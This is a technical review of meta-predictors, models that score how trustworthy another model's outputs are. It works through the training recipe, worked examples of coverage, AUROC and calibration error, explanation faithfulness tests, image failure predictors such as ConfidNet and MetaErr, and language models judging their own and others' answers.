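# Meta-predictors that estimate when a model's predictions and explanations can be trusted

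## What a meta-predictor does and how it is scored

A meta-predictor estimates how likely another model's prediction or explanation is to be sound. The other model is called the base model, and the estimate is a single number called the trust score. In most applications, this score determines what happens to the output next.

Predicting whether a language model's exam answers are right is a simple case. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, collected several language models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects. They then trained another language model to read a question with its answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. A system can use that probability to send answers above some threshold to the user and the rest to a person or a stronger model. One of their tests counted how many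 answers each scoring method could let through while keeping the error rate among those answers within 5%.

The idea of abstaining when a trust score is too low dates to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, according to *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gives the rule in a general form. Let f(x) be the base model's output on input x, s(x, f(x)) the trust score and τ the threshold. The system returns f(x) when s(x, f(x)) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise.

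Chow's work also suggests that a second model may not be needed when a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that outputs given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. The classifier's own top probability is then the best score available. The case for a meta-predictor therefore depends on the many situations where probabilities are uncalibrated or missing. Neural networks often give probabilities that are too high. A captioning model can write any sentence, so it has no finite list of answers to spread its probabilities over, which is why Sarkar and colleagues attach an outside scorer. Explanations usually come with no probability.

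### The training recipe

Building a meta-predictor usually takes four steps:

1. Run the base model on labelled cases that played no part in its training. A network makes few mistakes on examples it has already learned, and those few are a poor guide to the mistakes it will make later.
2. Mark each output good or bad.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the mark.
4. Set the threshold on fresh data.

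*MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) does this for image classifiers in nearly its simplest form. It holds back some of the data available for training the base model, marks each held-back image 1 if the base model labels it correctly and 0 if not, and trains a second network to predict the mark. The training loss is binary cross-entropy, which for each image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the meta-predictor gave to the correct mark. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 if the base model was right and 2.30 if it was wrong. Over many similar images, the total loss is lowest when the score equals the share that the base model got right, so training pushes scores towards true frequencies but does not guarantee them when data is limited.

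The mark can be a number instead of a yes or no. Totakura and Chakraborty suggest using the size of the error for a base model that predicts a quantity, and the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines for one that outlines objects in a picture.

Grading is harder when the base model writes paragraphs. Xiao and colleagues let the models reply in free text, which averaged about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Another language model then graded the replies against the correct answers, so the meta-predictor also learns from any mistakes the grader makes. For each base model, they used 70% of the graded replies for training (nearly 10,000) and 25% for testing (nearly 3,500). When the scores needed correcting afterwards, they used another 5% to match scores to how often replies were correct.

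The fourth step needs its own data because a threshold chosen to give few errors on one set of cases will look better on that set than anywhere else. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) studies a model that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina, fitting thresholds on four images and applying them unchanged to twenty others. Four images is a small sample, though each contains many pixels. Even a properly fitted threshold depends on new cases resembling the ones used to build the meta-predictor. When they differ, which is called distribution shift, the threshold and the scores may no longer mean what they did before.

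### What goes into the classifier

The designer also has to choose what information the classifier uses. *MetaErr* uses only the base model's input, so it can flag an image before the base model processes it. However, it can only learn which kinds of case are hard, and cannot detect when a particular answer looks odd.

Adding the model's output to the input removes that limit. Xiao and colleagues train one version on the question alone, one on the question plus the letter of the chosen answer, and one on the question plus the full written reply, to measure how much each addition contributes. None of these versions uses the base model's internals.

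Someone with access to the network's internals can use its hidden states, the vectors of numbers it holds at each layer while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict some property, such as whether the answer will be right. If the base model also gives an explanation, the classifier can take that explanation as input too, either as evidence about the answer or as the thing being judged.

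Some trust scores need no training of their own. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the classifier's largest class probability after calibration, keeping the images with the highest values and referring the rest. This score is the standard baseline, and a trained meta-predictor is not worth training unless it can beat it. Sarkar and colleagues use an outside model that places images and sentences in a common space, and score a caption by how close it lies to its image. They find that this closeness alone is a rather weak score, and improve it by comparing against stored pairs of images and captions. Untrained scores still need a threshold, and are evaluated with the same tests as trained ones.

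### Ten answers

Suppose a base model has answered ten questions, seven of them correctly, and a meta-predictor has scored every answer. The table lists the answers from the highest score to the lowest. Its last two columns show the coverage and selective risk if the system accepts every answer down to that row. Coverage is the share of all answers that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers.

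| Trust score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | right | 10% | 0 |
| .90 | right | 20% | 0 |
| .85 | right | 30% | 0 |
| .80 | right | 40% | 0 |
| .75 | wrong | 50% | 1 in 5 |
| .70 | right | 60% | 1 in 6 |
| .60 | right | 70% | 1 in 7 |
| .50 | wrong | 80% | 2 in 8 |
| .40 | right | 90% | 2 in 9 |
| .30 | wrong | 100% | 3 in 10 |

A threshold of .65 accepts six of the ten answers, one of them wrong. Coverage is therefore 60% and selective risk is 1 in 6, compared with 3 in 10 for a user who accepts everything. The four answers below the threshold go to someone else, even though two of them were right. Handing answers over nearly always involves some waste of this kind.

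AUROC measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher score. Here, seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The wrong answer at .75 scores below four right ones, the one at .50 below six, and the one at .30 below all seven. The right answer therefore scores higher in 17 of the 21 pairs, for an AUROC of about 0.81. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1. Maganti interprets his AUROC of 0.881 the same way, as meaning that the score puts 88.1% of pairs of wrong and right pixels in the correct order.

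Plotting the last two columns of the table against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman et al., 2018) proposed the area under this curve as a measure of how good a confidence score is. In the paper's example, a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred categories, had a selective risk of about 6% when it kept the more confident half of its predictions. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses a version of this area that averages the risks over all rows, which gives 0.128 for the ten answers. A perfect ranking would still score 0.065, because the last rows have to include the three wrong answers, and a random ranking would average 0.30.

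The area therefore depends on both how often the base model errs and how well the score ranks its errors, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out in a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra. A meta-predictor attached to a weak base model will look worse by this measure than an equally good one attached to a strong base model. Conventions for computing the area also vary, so areas from different papers are not safe to compare. For example, the Pap smear study integrates over a slightly different range and warns that this makes its values a little larger.

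An operator usually wants something more direct, such as the highest coverage possible at a risk of no more than 5%. In the table, a threshold of .78 accepts four answers, all of them right, but four are too few to show that the risk is that low. Even if answers were wrong half the time, all four would be right in one trial in sixteen. *When should we trust the annotation?* therefore uses a procedure that takes a target risk and a permitted chance of exceeding it, and returns a threshold, which the study then checks on held-out data. With only ten answers, the procedure could not certify a 5% risk at any threshold under any reasonable choice of those settings.

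### Good ranking, bad probabilities

Calibration is a separate matter from ranking. To measure it, one sorts the outputs into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of cases it holds:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average score in bin b|

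where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N the total. Put the six highest answers in one bin and the other four in another. The upper six have an average score of .825 and five of them are right, or .833. The lower four average .45 and half are right. The ECE is .6 × .008 + .4 × .05, about .025, which is very good.

Replacing each score s with .9 + s/10 keeps the scores in the same order and moves them to between .93 and .995. AUROC is therefore still 17/21, and a suitably moved threshold still accepts the same six answers. But the average score is now nearly .97 for a model that is right 70% of the time, and the ECE in the same two bins is .27. A user who read .93 as a 93% chance of being right would accept even the lowest-scored answer. Giving every answer a score of .70 instead makes the calibration perfect, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because the scores no longer rank right answers above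 wrong ones.

Xiao and colleagues saw this when they had Llama3.1-8B, a small open language model, turn questions into database queries. Their trust score was the probability that a language model with no special training would answer "yes" when asked whether the query was right. The AUROC was .891 and the ECE was .352. When the scores were treated as yes-or-no verdicts, they were correct only 59.5% of the time. Training on labeled examples mostly corrected the scale of the scores. It reduced the ECE to .028 and raised the share of correct verdicts to 87.3%, while the AUROC barely changed, at .901.

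Maganti's results also show that calibration and ranking can change separately. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides the log-odds behind every probability by one constant, so it cannot change their order. In one of his set-ups it left the AUROC at .722 and made the ECE slightly worse, from .035 to .043. He concludes that calibration is the wrong target for deciding which cases to hand over for review. That seems right for someone who sets the threshold by looking at outcomes on validation data, since only the order of the scores matters there. It is too strong for someone who calculates the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews, because then the score has to be a probability.

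ECE depends on how the scores are binned. Putting each of the ten original scores in its own bin raises ECE from .025 to .335, although the scores are the same. *ShiftGuard* and Maganti both use fifteen bins of equal width, and Xiao and colleagues report a second calibration measure because ECE is so variable. The problem is smaller with a few thousand cases, but small differences in ECE between two papers mean little.

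### Explanations, and what stands in for the truth

All of this arithmetic assumes that somebody can mark an output right or wrong. For explanations that is the hard part.

Feature attribution, a common kind of explanation, gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the attribution method LIME, uses the example of a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache get positive weights, "no fatigue" gets a negative one, and a doctor can look at the list before deciding whether to act on the diagnosis. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) covers feature attribution, explanations in ordinary sentences, and chain of thought (the steps a language model writes out before its answer).

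An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, and plausible if it seems right to a person. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an explanation that was implausible but apparently faithful. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction pointed to words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These are absurd reasons, but they reflected a real quirk of the data. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Because the predictions were mostly right, a meta-predictor with access only to labels would not have flagged a problem.

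People worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful than about the reverse. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and produces similar ones for a model's decisions. Its text will tend to be convincing, but nothing ties it to how the model reached its decision. They argue that such an explanation may be the worst outcome where faithfulness has legal consequences.

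Later tests can show whether the patient's flu diagnosis was right, but there is no comparable test for whether "headache" led the model to that diagnosis. The second step of the recipe still requires marking the explanation, so it needs a substitute for the true answer, and every candidate has a weakness.

People could supply the training labels by rating explanations or by highlighting the parts of the input that should matter. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that this assumes the classifier relies on the same features as a person would, which is often false. A meta-predictor trained on these labels learns how plausible an explanation seems to people, which may differ from how accurately it describes the classifier.

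The more common stand-in is a test on the model itself, which changes the input and measures how the output changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three such tests. Sufficiency keeps only the words that the explanation highlights and measures how far the model's score drops; a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness deletes those words instead, and a large drop is good. Infidelity perturbs the input at random, uses the attributions to predict the change in the score, and averages the squared error of those predictions. The paper proves that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, even though all three seem like reasonable measures of faithfulness.

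A small invented model shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. It gives a film review a .4 probability of being negative, adds .4 if the review contains "awful" or "dreadful" or both, and adds .1 if it contains "overlong". A review with all three words gets .9. One explanation of this result names "awful" and another names "overlong". Keeping only "awful" lowers the probability by .1, to .8, while keeping only "overlong" lowers it by .4, to .5, so "awful" scores better on sufficiency. Removing "awful" leaves the probability at .9 because "dreadful" is still there, while removing "overlong" lowers it to .8, so "overlong" scores better on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because "awful" is nearly enough by itself but is redundant when "dreadful" is present.

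Deleting words also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because the input is unusual rather than because the word is missing.

Despite the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves several choices open, and that how people use an explanation can justify some of those choices. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. The rules and purposes of such notices support some choices about how to test them and leave others unresolved. Two teams could therefore build meta-predictors with the same recipe and the same base model, but accept different explanations because one marked them by sufficiency and the other by comprehensiveness. Each team could report a high AUROC, measured against its own marks.

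Another stand-in is predictive power, the idea that a good explanation lets someone predict what the model will do. Research on it uses "meta-predictor" in other senses. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) use the term for the explanation itself. Such an explanation is a rule, such as "the classifier reports a robin exactly when the picture shows one", and its faithfulness is how accurately it predicts the classifier's behavior. Colin and colleagues use the term for a person who studies a model's explanations and then tries to predict the model's outputs on new images.

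In bioinformatics, "meta-predictor" has yet another meaning: a tool that combines the results of several existing predictors. *Computational approaches for predicting variant impact* notes that some studies call this a "consensus" instead. In *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, such combinations tend to reach higher AUROCs than single tools. Those AUROCs measure how well a tool separates harmful genetic variants from benign ones, not how well it identifies another model's mistakes.

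## Image classifiers: learning to predict mistakes from past mistakes

Image classification is convenient for testing meta-predictors because every test image comes with its correct label. MetaErr, which Totakura and Chakraborty published in April 2026, learns from held-out images marked by whether the classifier labeled them correctly, and takes only the image as input. Because it does not use the classifier's design, features or probabilities, it would work even on a classifier available only as an online service.

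The main experiments used GoogLeNet as the base model and ResNet50, a larger image network, as the meta-predictor. Totakura and Chakraborty deliberately trained the base model badly to test the method on a classifier that errs often. It correctly classified 64% of test images from CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories), 23% from CIFAR-100 and 20% from SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then ranked the test images by trust score and measured accuracy among the accepted images at each coverage level from 10% to 100%.

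One competing method used the classifier's own top probability. Others used its raw outputs, its features, or repeated runs with parts of the network switched off at random. The table gives the accuracy among accepted images for three typical cases, along with the best accuracy any ranking could reach.

| Dataset | Coverage | Best possible | Top probability | MetaErr | Average of the two scores |
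|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 91.5% | 90.9% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 77.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.2% |
| SVHN | 30% | 65.2% | 63.2% | 65.2% | 66.5% |

The "best possible" column shows the accuracy that a perfect ranking would give. If the classifier is right on 64.08% of images and the system accepts 70% of them, that accuracy is 64.08/70, or 91.5%. MetaErr's reported accuracy is within a tenth of a percentage point of this limit at every coverage on all three datasets. It would therefore have to identify the classifier's mistakes almost perfectly, after five passes through its training data and without access to the classifier's answers. The average of the two scores exceeds the limit, which is impossible, and so does one of the rivals on SVHN, with 69.0% at 30% coverage. Something in these tables must be wrong, so they are weak evidence that MetaErr beats the top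 probability, which is at most two points behind in the cases above.

The paper also tests MetaErr on a practical task, semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier labels unlabelled images itself and then trains on the labels that seem most reliable. The reported gains are smaller and more believable. With 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 45,000 unlabelled ones, using MetaErr to choose the labels gave a final accuracy of 47.4%, compared with 45.6% for the best rival method. With only 500 labelled images, there was no gain.

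### Predicting the probability of the true class

If predictions are marked only right or wrong, a narrow miss counts the same as a wild one. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) instead trained a meta-predictor, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.

Suppose a ten-class classifier gives a picture a .90 probability of being a cat and .06 of being a dog. The top probability is .90 whatever the picture shows, but the true-class probability is .90 if it shows a cat and .06 if it shows a dog. A wrong answer can therefore have as high a top probability as a right one, but its true-class probability is usually low.

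Two guarantees follow, for a classifier with K classes:

- If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the answer is right, because no other class can have more.
- If it is below 1/K, the answer is wrong, because the other classes average more than 1/K and at least one of them must be ahead.

When the true class's probability is between 1/K and 1/2, the prediction can be right or wrong. A true class with probability .40 is predicted if the next most likely class has .35, but not if another class has .45. Corbière and colleagues found that very few CIFAR-10 images fell in this overlap between right and wrong predictions.

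This clean separation depends on knowing the true class, which is needed to calculate the true-class probability. On a new image, ConfidNet has to estimate that probability, and the estimate separates errors from correct predictions much less well than the actual value does.

ConfidNet is a stack of five fully connected layers attached to the classifier's second-to-last layer, so unlike MetaErr it needs access to the network's internals. It is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the true-class probability. A second stage adjusts a copy of the classifier's feature-extracting layers for estimating confidence, so the classifier's own predictions stay the same. Making the stack deeper did not help, according to *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a longer account of the method.

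On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet raised AUROC from .915 for the top probability to .921. The gain was larger on the measure Corbière and colleagues preferred, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which is high when the lowest-scored answers include most of the mistakes and little else. That area rose from 45.4% to 49.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 37.7% to 57.4% with a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they trained ConfidNet on right/wrong marks instead of the graded target, the CIFAR-10 figure fell to 48.0%, still better than the top probability. They suspect the graded target helps because it gives the network more information about each image, which matters most when there are few errors to learn from.

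### Too few mistakes to learn from

The more accurate a classifier is, the fewer errors a meta-predictor has to learn from. A classifier that is 95% accurate makes 500 errors in 10,000 images. The other 9,500 images mostly teach the meta-predictor to recognize correct answers, and a meta-predictor that called every answer right would be right 95% of the time. *ShiftGuard* used 1,000 images to fit its scores, and its classifier was right on 92.4% of them, leaving 76 errors. Ten classes allow 90 different confusions of one class with another, so there was less than one example of each on average. Real errors cluster; on ShiftGuard's test set, the classifier took dogs for cats 67 times and cats for dogs 66 times. This clustering helps a little with the common confusions but leaves almost no examples of the rare ones.

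Holding back more images would supply more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier. ConfidNet avoids this trade-off by learning from the classifier's own training images, contrary to usual practice. When Corbière and colleagues used a held-out tenth of the data instead, the precision-recall figure dropped from 57.3% to 33.4% for the small MNIST network, but only from 49.9% to 48.9% on CIFAR-10.

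CIFAR-100 was the exception, with a tiny gain from held-out data. This may be because the held-out images contained almost as many errors as the training images, and those errors were more like the ones the classifier would make later. The classifier was 95.6% accurate on its training images and 66.0% on the held-out ones. If the held-out tenth was 5,000 images out of 50,000, it contained about 1,700 errors, compared with about 2,000 in the much larger training part.

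Training on held-out errors is good advice when there are enough of them. MetaErr's experiments had plenty, because a classifier with 64% accuracy gets more than a third of its images wrong. The experiments show little about how well the method would work on an accurate classifier, which is the case of most practical interest.

### The classifier's own probability

The top probability takes no extra computation and has proved hard to beat. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared it with ConfidNet and other methods on six image collections. The tests included ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known categories, and categories absent from training. None of the published methods beat the top probability across this range.

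ConfidNet's results against the plain top probability were mixed. On slides of human tissue, the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was .005 for ConfidNet and .010 for the top probability. ConfidNet was also slightly ahead on CIFAR-10, but it was far behind on photographs from wildlife cameras, at .143 against .062. A user choosing a method in advance would not know which result to expect.

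Jaeger and colleagues also use Monte Carlo dropout as a baseline, taking the top probability averaged over fifty runs with random parts of the network switched off. This takes extra computation, but it beat ConfidNet on CIFAR-10 because dropout made the classifier more accurate. There were fewer errors to find, and fewer went undetected overall, even though ConfidNet was better at ranking errors, as its inventors had reported.

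They also found that many comparisons had accidentally put the baseline at a disadvantage. Classifiers often give probabilities so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 1, which erases the order of those answers. For one network on CIFAR-10, storing numbers with 64 bits instead of the standard 32 raised the AUROC of the top probability from .859 to .949, so a new method could have gained nine points on the baseline from rounding alone.

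In medical imaging, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found no advanced score that consistently beat the top probability across datasets.

*From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares scores for predicting failures in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image, here a street scene. Kang and colleagues counted a connected region as a failure if it overlapped no real region of the same class, and used each score to reject about a tenth of the regions in every image. One score came from an adapted version of MetaSeg, an older method that predicts failures from the size of a region and the spread of its pixel probabilities. Across three networks and four sets of images, ranking by what the paper calls "direct probability" left fewer failures than MetaSeg in ten of twelve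 comparisons, and the other two showed no clear difference.

"Direct probability" is a logistic regression fitted to the size, shape and pixel probabilities of each region, so it is also a trained meta-predictor, not the network's own output as the name suggests. The result is a reason not to replace a good meta-predictor with another one, but it provides little evidence about the network's raw probabilities.

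MetaSeg beat ranking by the entropy of the direct probability in all twelve comparisons. Entropy was a weak baseline because it measures how uncertain a forecast is. A region with a 95% chance of failure has the same entropy as one with a 5% chance, so ranking by entropy keeps both.

One of the twelve cases also shows that choosing a score by AUROC can mislead. MetaSeg had a higher AUROC than the direct probability (.842 against .838), yet it left failures in slightly more of the accepted regions (24.7% against 24.5%). Kang and colleagues calculated AUROC over all regions together but made the cut separately within each image.

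### When a separate score adds something

Sometimes a meta-predictor has to work without probabilities from the model it is judging. A classifier's owner may not release them, or a network may estimate a person's age without giving a probability. A method like MetaErr still works in these cases because it needs only the image, and it also saves time if the classifier is slow to run.

When the top probability is available, a second score helps only if it contains information that the probability lacks. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, studied scores that measure how far an image's features lie from those of training images. When they used the distance alone, measuring it to the predicted class rather than to all classes together raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. The gain fell to about 0.2 points when they combined the distance with the top probability, which already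 contained most of the distance's information about how well the classes separate. The same redundancy may explain why *ShiftGuard* detected errors less well after adding a feature distance to its confidence scores.

Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most and uses the rest to measure each image's distance from correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It converts this distance to a percentile and combines it with the percentile of the top probability in a weighted sum of logarithms. Only the weight needs tuning, so the shortage of errors matters much less than it does for ConfidNet. CANARY matched or improved on the top probability in 382 of 385 tests under distribution shift. The gains were largest where the top probability ranked errors poorly, and they could be very small. For two versions of the same network,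 AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points for the one with the worse baseline and by 0.08 for the other.

Another method checks whether an answer stays the same after small changes to the image. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tried this with slight rotations, blurring and four other alterations. On clean images, the resulting score performed worse than the top probability for every family of networks. For one family, its AUROC was .057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

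They also give a mathematical reason. Let γ be the lead of the top class over the runner-up in the classifier's raw scores, and Δ the change in those scores when the image is altered. The answer can change only if

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the change. The classifier's output already contains γ. Stability can therefore add something only if, among images with the same lead, the scores of wrong answers move further than those of right ones. They barely did: the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of .515.

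The check was useful when the probabilities were corrupted. Kalita and Singh altered images to fool the classifier, and the stability score separated these from clean images with an AUROC of .83. The top probability had an AUROC of .37 because the attacked images usually had higher probabilities than the clean ones. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but far fewer of the attacks then succeed. Stability also helped on images with added noise, but not on kinds of shift absent from training.

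A model's confidence can also track its failure rate overall but barely help to tell which of several similarly confident outputs are wrong. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) examines a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The network failed on 64% of image pairs in the least confident quarter and on a smaller share in the others. Within each quarter, though, its confidence distinguished failures from successes little better than chance, while a trained probe still distinguished them well.

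Even so, the probe helped little in deciding when to switch from VGGT to another method, LoMa. LoMa scored 50.8% on the benchmark against VGGT's 19.9%, and picking the better of the two in each case with perfect hindsight would have given only 52.1%. Using the probe to choose gave 51.1%, 0.3 percentage points more than always using LoMa.

### Error bars for the meta-predictor

A meta-predictor is a trained model, so it can fail for the same reasons as the classifier it evaluates. In *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021) address this by training another model on the meta-predictor's errors. Their meta-predictor scores each case in a batch of unlabelled data and averages the scores to estimate the base model's accuracy on the batch. The added model, which they call the uncertainty model, puts an interval around that estimate.

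To learn how wrong such estimates can be, the uncertainty model needs many examples of batches that differ from the original data. Elder and colleagues created these by resampling fifteen public datasets so that some kinds of case became more or less common. They produced about 300 batches for most datasets, and tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others. The results of classifiers trained to tell the new batch from the old test data, which they can do easily only if the data has changed, were among the most useful inputs.

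A good interval is just wide enough to contain the true accuracy. For each batch, the penalty is α times the amount by which the interval falls short, or 1 − α times the amount by which it is too wide. Suppose the meta-predictor estimates an accuracy of 85%, the true accuracy is 78%, and α is 0.9. An interval of plus or minus 5 points falls 2 points short, for a penalty of 1.8, while one of plus or minus 10 points is 3 points too wide, for a penalty of 0.3.

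With a trained meta-predictor, intervals based on the ordinary standard error had an average cost of 2.41, compared with 1.33 for the uncertainty model. Rescaling the standard errors to fit the artificial scenarios reduced the cost to 1.77 without an additional model.

These experiments used tables of data rather than images, and the intervals describe average accuracy on a batch, so they can't show whether the score for a single picture is reliable. The uncertainty model also depends on real changes resembling the artificial ones, and a further model trained to check it would depend on similar assumptions. Someone still has to label some new data by hand to find out whether the models work together on it, although Elder and colleagues wanted to reduce that labeling.

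## Language model answers: does a model know its own errors better than an outsider does?

A language model can act as its own meta-predictor. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduces two scores for this. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "yes" when it is shown a question with an answer and asked whether the answer is right. For P(IK), short for "I know", the model sees only the question and estimates whether it will answer correctly.

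Neither score needs a second model, and both might have an advantage over any outside judge. A model's hidden states may show whether it recalled a fact or made up something plausible, even if the written answer reads the same either way. If that information exists and is useful, a meta-predictor should use the base model itself. Otherwise, one outside model can judge many base models, and an operator can pick the best judge available.

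### Two models judging each other

Xiao and colleagues had two models of nearly the same size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, predict their own and each other's results on MMLU. They fine-tuned the predicting model on a record of which questions the predicted model had answered correctly, then gave it new questions without the answers. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

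These accuracies are not very informative by themselves, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and a predictor that always chose "right" would do about as well as either model. That predictor would score no better than chance on AUROC. The table gives the AUROC for each pairing, first with only the question visible and then with the full reply as well.

| Predictor | Qwen's results, question only | Llama's results, question only | Qwen's results, with reply | Llama's results, with reply |
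|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | .763 | .753 | .838 | .875 |
| Llama3-70B | .732 | .747 | .784 | .788 |

Qwen predicted better than Llama in every column, including those for Llama's own results. When only the question was visible, Qwen's lead was .031 AUROC on its own results and .006 on Llama's. A little self-knowledge would produce this pattern, adding about .01 AUROC when a model predicts itself. But with about 3,500 test questions, a difference that small could easily be chance.

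When the predictors could read the reply, the pattern reversed. Qwen's lead was smaller on its own answers (.054) than on Llama's (.087). A model is at a disadvantage in judging its own answers because it relies on the same knowledge that produced them. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer "Sydney" and then rate that answer correct. An outsider with different knowledge gaps is more likely to catch the mistake.

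A more capable model therefore judges answers better than the model that gave them. Gemma3-4B, trained to judge its own answers, was right 68.7% of the time, while the larger Gemma3-12B and Gemma3-27B, trained on the same record, reached 81.7% and 83.1%. Xiao and colleagues also compared five small models without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, and Mistral-7B judged its own answers worse (AUROC .633) than any of the other four judged them (.736 to .844).

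Models also seem to favour an answer because it is theirs. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), confidence in one group of wrong answers was close to zero when the user proposed them and as high as 60% when they appeared as the model's own. This may partly explain why P(True) is often too high.

### Learning from eight models' records

If a model has no special insight into its own errors, it does not need its own separately trained judge. Xiao and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the marked answers of eight models together: four sizes of Qwen2.5, two Llama models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-8B itself. The input to the resulting generalized correctness model (GCM) contains a question, the name of the model that answered, its answer, and a request to say "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is correct. Training applies the cross-entropy loss only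 to the "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is the trust score.

For comparison, they trained a single-model version for each base model on that model's answers alone. They also varied how much of the reply each version could read. These are the results for Llama3.1-8B's answers.

| Input | Single-model accuracy | Single-model AUROC | GCM accuracy | GCM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | .704 | .735 | .720 | .781 |
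| Question and chosen letter | .745 | .810 | .789 | .852 |
| Question and full reply | .792 | .857 | .820 | .890 |

A predictor that sees only the question can learn which subjects the base model is weak in. Some of what it learns also applies to other models, because models tend to be weak in the same subjects. In each of ten MMLU subjects, the standard deviation of the eight models' accuracies was below five percentage points.

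The chosen letter lets the predictor compare the answer with its own knowledge. Including the letter raised the GCM's accuracy by seven points and the single-model version's by four, so training on many models' answers seems to help a predictor apply that knowledge.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain from the full reply to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But a full reply also contains the reasoning, and some replies to mathematics questions ran past 1,000 tokens. A predictor could therefore use mistakes in the reasoning as well as phrasing that signals uncertainty. The experiment does not separate these effects.

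Nearly all of the predictor's ranking ability came from judging answers in general, although the researchers describe the skill as learned from each model's history of right and wrong answers. When they removed the model's name from the version that reads the question and letter, AUROC fell only from .852 to .847. Accuracy fell more, from .789 to .763, so knowing which model gave the answer mainly helped to set the level of the scores.

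On MMLU, the full GCM did well against P(True) and the single-model versions. The last two models in this table were not among the eight that supplied the GCM's training data.

| Base model | P(True) AUROC | P(True) ECE | Single-model AUROC | Single-model ECE | GCM AUROC | GCM ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | .807 | .219 | .857 | .017 | .890 | .023 |
| Gemma3-27B | .707 | .197 | .811 | .037 | .865 | .029 |
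| Llama3-70B | .584 | .200 | .803 | .029 | .849 | .025 |
| Phi-3-mini | .643 | .042 | .853 | .026 | .876 | .017 |
| Qwen3-32B | .861 | .074 | .876 | .022 | .877 | .029 |

The GCM improves on P(True) most clearly in calibration, lowering the ECE for Llama3.1-8B from .219 to .023. Its gain in ranking varies far more. Llama3-70B's P(True) barely separated right answers from wrong ones, while P(True) for Qwen3-32B, a newer model trained to reason at length, came within .016 of the GCM. P(True) may therefore come closer to the GCM on recent models than the other rows suggest.

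Much of the GCM's lead over the single-model versions came from extra training. Every predictor went through its training data once, but the GCM had eight times as much data. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until they stopped improving, the single-model version for Llama3.1-8B rose from .857 to .894 and the GCM from .890 to .912. Pooling the records still helped, but the gap shrank from .033 to .018.

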